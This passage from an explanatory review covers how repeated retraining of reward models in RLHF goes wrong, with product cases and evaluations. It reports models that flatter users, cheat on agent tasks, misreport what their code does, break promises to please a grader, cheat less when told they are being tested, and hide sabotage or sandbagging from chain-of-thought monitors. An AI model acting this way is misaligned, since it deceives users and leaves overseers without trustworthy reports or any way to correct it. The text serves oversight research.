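The direction comes from existing data in which each prompt has seven ranked answers. The criteria also have to reproduce that ranking, although the writer never sees the answers. With both rewards, the criteria reached an average accuracy of 58.1% on six benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 56.9% without the ranked answers and to 52.7% without the reward for separating answers. That reward may have helped so much partly because it removes ties. The untrained writer scored 36.4% on a benchmark of paired answers, well below guessing, which suggests that many of its ties counted as errors. GPT-4 ranked the seven answers, so the method passes on GPT-4's judgment of quality, including any mistakes in it.

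In Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, the direction comes from the old criteria. Their method, RACE, looks for prompts on which the answers differ in wording but receive nearly equal scores. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and then rewards new criteria for widening the gap between them:

reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

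Suppose the old criteria gave two answers 0.90 and 0.88, but the second answer is better. New criteria that put the second answer ahead by 0.05 earn −1, the lowest possible reward, while criteria that put the first ahead by 0.05 earn +1. So RACE strengthens the old criteria's slight preferences and penalizes new criteria that correct them. If all the answers have the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as better, so the choice is arbitrary.

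RACE nevertheless outperformed the best earlier method of this type, with its policies averaging 73.0% rather than 71.3% on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Judgments based on its criteria were also more accurate on two separate benchmarks. The judge that applied the criteria had only 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the policy. Evidently the faint preferences were right often enough that strengthening them helped. These averages do not show what happened on the prompts where the old ranking was wrong.

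In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested training without an outside guide to quality. The policy and the model that writes the criteria share a base model and are trained together at every step on medical questions. In the full version, the criteria model is rewarded for criteria that separate the answers, cover different topics, resemble criteria written by people, and help the policy revise its answers. A second version drops the human criteria and judges revisions by the criteria model's own criteria. The table gives the results for a policy with 4 billion parameters.

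| Training | HealthBench, hard medical questions | Other medical questions | General chat, out of 10 | Instructions followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Imitation only, the start for the rows below | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Fixed human criteria | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| Changing criteria, guided by human ones | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
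| Changing criteria, no human guide | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without the human guide, the policy gained almost as much on the benchmark it had trained for, but fell below its starting point on the other three. The fixed human criteria had a similar effect, so human input alone did not prevent the decline. The best results came from criteria that changed with the policy and stayed close to a human standard. The unguided writer became much better at judging safety, which medical questions emphasize, but worse at judging whether an answer followed instructions.

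Ding and colleagues call the second version fully self-supervised, but a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the answers against the criteria throughout. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that model's knowledge. The same model also graded answers in the evaluation, so a consistent mistake would have raised both the reward and the test score. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

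### Errors that judge and policy share

A second model that provides the labels helps most if it makes different mistakes from the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

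In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Training a policy on such a judge's labels would do little to correct the errors the two share. Ding and colleagues warn that their method could amplify shared biases in this way, since the policy and the criteria writer start from the same model.

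A stronger judge from another company may remove many ordinary mistakes but still share the ones that matter most for retraining. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the feedback's accuracy separately from the policy's ability. In the loop, this means checking a sample of each round's labels against evidence that neither model produced, such as the result of running a program or the verdict of an expert with enough time.

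## What deployed systems show

Since 2022, companies have repeatedly retrained reward models on the outputs of their commercial chatbots, using far more labels than most research experiments do. They mostly judge the results by what labelers and users prefer, so their reports are better evidence about errors in the reward model than about errors made by labelers.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta

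*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. Paid online workers chatted with the policy and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and had the workers chat with the new policy. They did this because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where there were few training examples, and a policy trained to score highly would supply more.

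The researchers kept all the earlier comparisons and trained a new policy each time. They also separated the effect of fresher labels from the effect of more labels, which the study by Wolf and colleagues did not do. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. A second learned from the same number of comparisons, of which a third involved the original model, a third involved replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third came from the retrained policies. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

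However, the same pool of workers supplied the labels and judged the resulting model. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Retraining on their choices would reward invented links, and workers from the same pool would then count those links as an improvement in the final comparison. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, whereas the labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with that study's researchers 77% of the time.

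The company's labeling instructions caused another problem. To collect data on harmful behavior, it had workers provoke the policy and pick the more harmful reply. These comparisons taught the policy what to avoid but contained few examples of thoughtful answers to difficult requests. Some early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed even slight displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have supplied the missing examples. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and they planned to ask workers for the best reply in future.

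Meta retrained on a similar schedule for its open-weight chatbot Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. They gave much the same reason as Anthropic, that a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it isn't trained on the newest policy's outputs. By the third version, Meta's reward models scored the policy's answers above ChatGPT's more than half the time, though the same reward models had also guided its training. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhymes because the team had trained it only on the best answers from the second. The team trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier versions.

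### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the retraining loop in a product. It describes the development of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight were released to users.

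After each release, Meta filters the new conversations for privacy and safety and selects a varied sample. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. Developers then retrain a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the new and earlier comparisons. They train the next policy from Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model, rather than from the previous policy. They first fine-tune it on replies that the reward model rated highly, then use reinforcement learning. Restarting from the original model was also the most reliable choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

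Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on labels from earlier and later months. For the results in the table, annotators judged replies in finished conversations, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September 2024 labels | October labels | November labels | December labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
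| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was right more than 70% of the time on labels from the months it had trained on, but only 56% to 62% on labels from later months. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy on later labels was only 50% to 55%. Retraining restored accuracy each time, and keeping the old labels preserved it on the earlier months.

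The table also roughly tests whether the loop had settled. Near a stable point, a reward model should do about as well on the next month's labels as on its own month's. Instead, accuracy fell by 15 points from September to October, 16 from October to November, and 11 from November to December. The smaller final drop could indicate convergence, but three steps are too few to establish a trend. What the reward model had to predict also changed for reasons outside the loop, because Meta added features such as image generation and adjusted the questions it asked annotators during the project.

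Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair. On test pairs with one randomly chosen judgment each, trained reward models were 59% to 60% accurate, barely better than an untrained one at 59%. On pairs where all three people agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. Training on single, noisy judgments worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, as expected when errors are mostly random.

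### Week-long trials with users

Meta tested each launched version in a randomized trial, typically giving the new model to 10% of users and the current one to another 10% for a week. The two main measures were engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

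Seven of the eight launched versions improved on the model they were tested against. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the progress came from image features rather than retraining. Letting characters produce pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting them offer pictures unprompted was the main reason for a further 2.1% in version 10.

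In a separate and more direct test of the value of recent data, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The trial varied the prompts used in policy training rather than the labels, but it also supports the idea that training works better on data close to what the current policy produces.

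### The version that scored too well

Version 12 was the exception. In its trial, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Before a launch, Meta gives the old and new versions the same prompts and counts how often the reward model prefers the new version's reply. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations with users, but only 43.7% on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors.

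Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. This is overoptimization, and it happened in a product that had already gone through 11 rounds of retraining. The high score alone gave no sign of the problem, but the gap between the two win rates did, much as disagreement between two reward models exposed overrated answers in Bukharin and colleagues' work. Comparing win rates would not catch an exploit that scores well on both kinds of conversation.

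Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions. Meta changed its instructions to annotators and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. But emoji use had also jumped in version 11, one of the most successful, so emojis alone probably do not explain the failure.

The reward model was only one cause of the emoji habit. In one experiment, the developers removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Even a perfectly retrained reward model would not have prevented this copying, so the developers also had to clean the training prompts.

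After version 12, Meta decided that a new version should win less than 65%, and ideally about 60%, of comparisons with its predecessor, as scored by the reward model. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, and engagement grew again. The limit is sensible, but a single failure is weak evidence for the exact number. Like a KL penalty, it restricts how far one round of training can exploit the reward model, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

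The ceiling also applies to each step rather than to the total change. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 60% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points. If eight successive versions each gained that much over the previous one and the gains added up, the last would lead the starting model by 3.2 points, a predicted preference of 96%. The policy could therefore drift slowly toward something the annotators overrate without exceeding the limit.

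### More conversation is not the same as a better one

The trials tested the annotators' judgments against what users later did, a check that most RLHF experiments lack. But engagement is itself a proxy, so the trials cannot show whether users were better off. People may return to a character because the conversations are good for them, or because it flatters them and they find it hard to stop, and either would raise breadth and depth. A week is also too short to distinguish lasting interest from curiosity about a new model.

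Other measurements in the study do not settle the question. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues interpret this as more uplifting and supportive conversation, though flattery would also raise the share. The rate at which characters violated the roles their creators had written fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Some abilities that do not affect engagement declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from.

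Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tend to say thank you and good night, so the predictors favored flattery. Users also tended to skip the rating when a character asked a useful clarifying question and to reward the final answer, so the predictors learned to favor long answers over questions. Meta used some of these predictions only to help choose examples for the policy to imitate.

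### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI used user ratings as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. The simulated users of Williams and colleagues had an extreme form of the same weakness.

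Before release, the update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a policy that had learned to please users would naturally do well on those measures. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI put the favorable numbers ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update.

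OpenAI was monitoring usage and feedback, and GPT‑4o's sycophancy became clear within two days of the full release. The company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began returning to the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a pattern that a small trial had missed quickly became obvious.

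Whether labelers can recognize an exploit depends partly on how many conversations they see. A user who has just received a compliment may rate the reply highly, while someone who reads many conversations sees that the model compliments everyone. Retraining on more ratings of individual replies would have reinforced the behavior. OpenAI instead added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioral problems, even when user trials look good.

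### Cheating rates in late 2026

By 2026 much of the concern had shifted to agents that use tools and write software. Figures on their cheating show how often exploits remain in finished models. They do not directly measure the effect of iterated retraining, because developers also train agents with automatic tests and change many things between versions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find hidden pieces of text by an intended route. All five sometimes took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, though no one had prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. With 475 runs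 of GPT-5.4, and presumably similar numbers for the others, differences that small could be due to chance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

More recent tests show lower rates for some companies' models. The security firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring system or overstep its authority. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The scenarios differ from AISI's, so the two sets of results cannot be used to show a trend.

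OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, including different pre-training data and different grading during reinforcement learning, but does not say which exploits prompted the new grading or whether it had to discard and repeat any training. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI withdrew a released product, so the case does not show how often developers undo a training run when they find an exploit.

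The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers look for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Most of these results came from tests that asked for concealment, so they show that Astra can hide misbehavior, not that it usually does. They still make the drop in flags harder to interpret.

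One critic, in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, doubts that Astra is much better aligned. The two models may have had similar training, and they came out less than two months apart, which would have left little time to correct serious problems. The critic infers this from the release dates, whereas the flags are at least a measurement. OpenAI's system card for Astra also lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results.

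### Models that learn what the grader wants

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which presents a way to measure how far a policy's behavior depends on what it expects to be rewarded. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor.

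Ordinary tests can't reveal this tendency as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then act alike. Simply telling the model that the grader wants something else is unreliable too, since it may disbelieve the claim or recognize a test. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs through further training on invented articles and textbooks. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The difference in behavior between the copies is the measure:

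grader gap = rate of a behavior when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the other party wants it

The policies were versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task turned out to require that tool.

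| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would have looked honest in any test run while it believed that honesty earned the reward. On harmless questions about programming style, the gap also tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents pitted users against the company's leadership without mentioning the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

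The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. A separate account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes training three models to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its grader gap on one style question from 33 to 86 points.

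These results support Cotra's view that training can produce a general strategy of satisfying the labeler. Højmark and colleagues share the concern that corrections may leave this strategy in place, and cite preliminary evidence that safety training generalizes less well when a model is more aware of its graders. But they tested o3 without the safety training that a product receives, and the effect varied between tasks, so the figures do not measure how reward-seeking the models of late 2026 are.

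### Why fewer detected exploits can mean two things

Developers count the exploits they detect, and that count can fall because there are fewer exploits or because they detect a smaller share. Suppose 10% of an older model's outputs contain exploits. Monitors catch one kind, found in 8% of outputs, and miss another, found in 2%. Corrections then halve the first kind, to 4%. If the second kind also halves, to 1%, the true rate falls to 5%. If the policy instead replaces the lost exploits with ones that monitors miss, the second kind rises to 6% and the true rate stays at 10%. In both cases, the detected rate falls by half.

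*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who writes as peralice, describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took tests that offered an easy way to cheat. In most of them, the model hardly ever seemed to cheat. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but these at first looked like false alarms because the model's description of its solution was in order. Closer inspection showed that the description did not match the code. The model had misreported the numbers it used, and the differences changed what the solution did.

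In one test where the model did cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The investigation took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a company that tested the newer model only in obvious test environments could greatly underestimate how often it cheats.

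Expert auditors with better information than the original labelers could distinguish real progress from better concealment. Given enough time, hidden test cases or known answers, they could check random outputs from the old and new models, including outputs that nobody had flagged. In the example above, 500 outputs from the old model would contain about 50 exploits, and 500 from the new model would contain about 25 if the progress was real and about 50 if it was not. Chance would typically shift each count by only five to seven. Developers would have to keep the findings out of training, or the next policy could learn to satisfy the auditors as well.

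Developers can also estimate how much their monitors miss by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose a monitor finds 60 exploits in a sample and human reviewers find 40, with 30 found by both. The monitor caught three-quarters of the reviewers' 40. If it catches the same share of all exploits, there are 80 in total, and both methods missed ten. This estimate of the total is too low when both methods tend to miss the same exploits, which is likely if the reviewers have the same limits as the people who trained the monitor. Developers can also estimate the detection rate by planting known exploits among the outputs, but only for the kinds they thought to plant.

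Apollo's method could show whether a finished model behaves well to satisfy its grader. The gap should be large if the policy's honesty depends on the expected reward, and near zero if the policy is honest regardless. But a small gap does not rule out exploits that the policy learned without any idea of a grader, such as silently dropping records in the three-program example. To find those, someone still has to check the programs' results against the original files.
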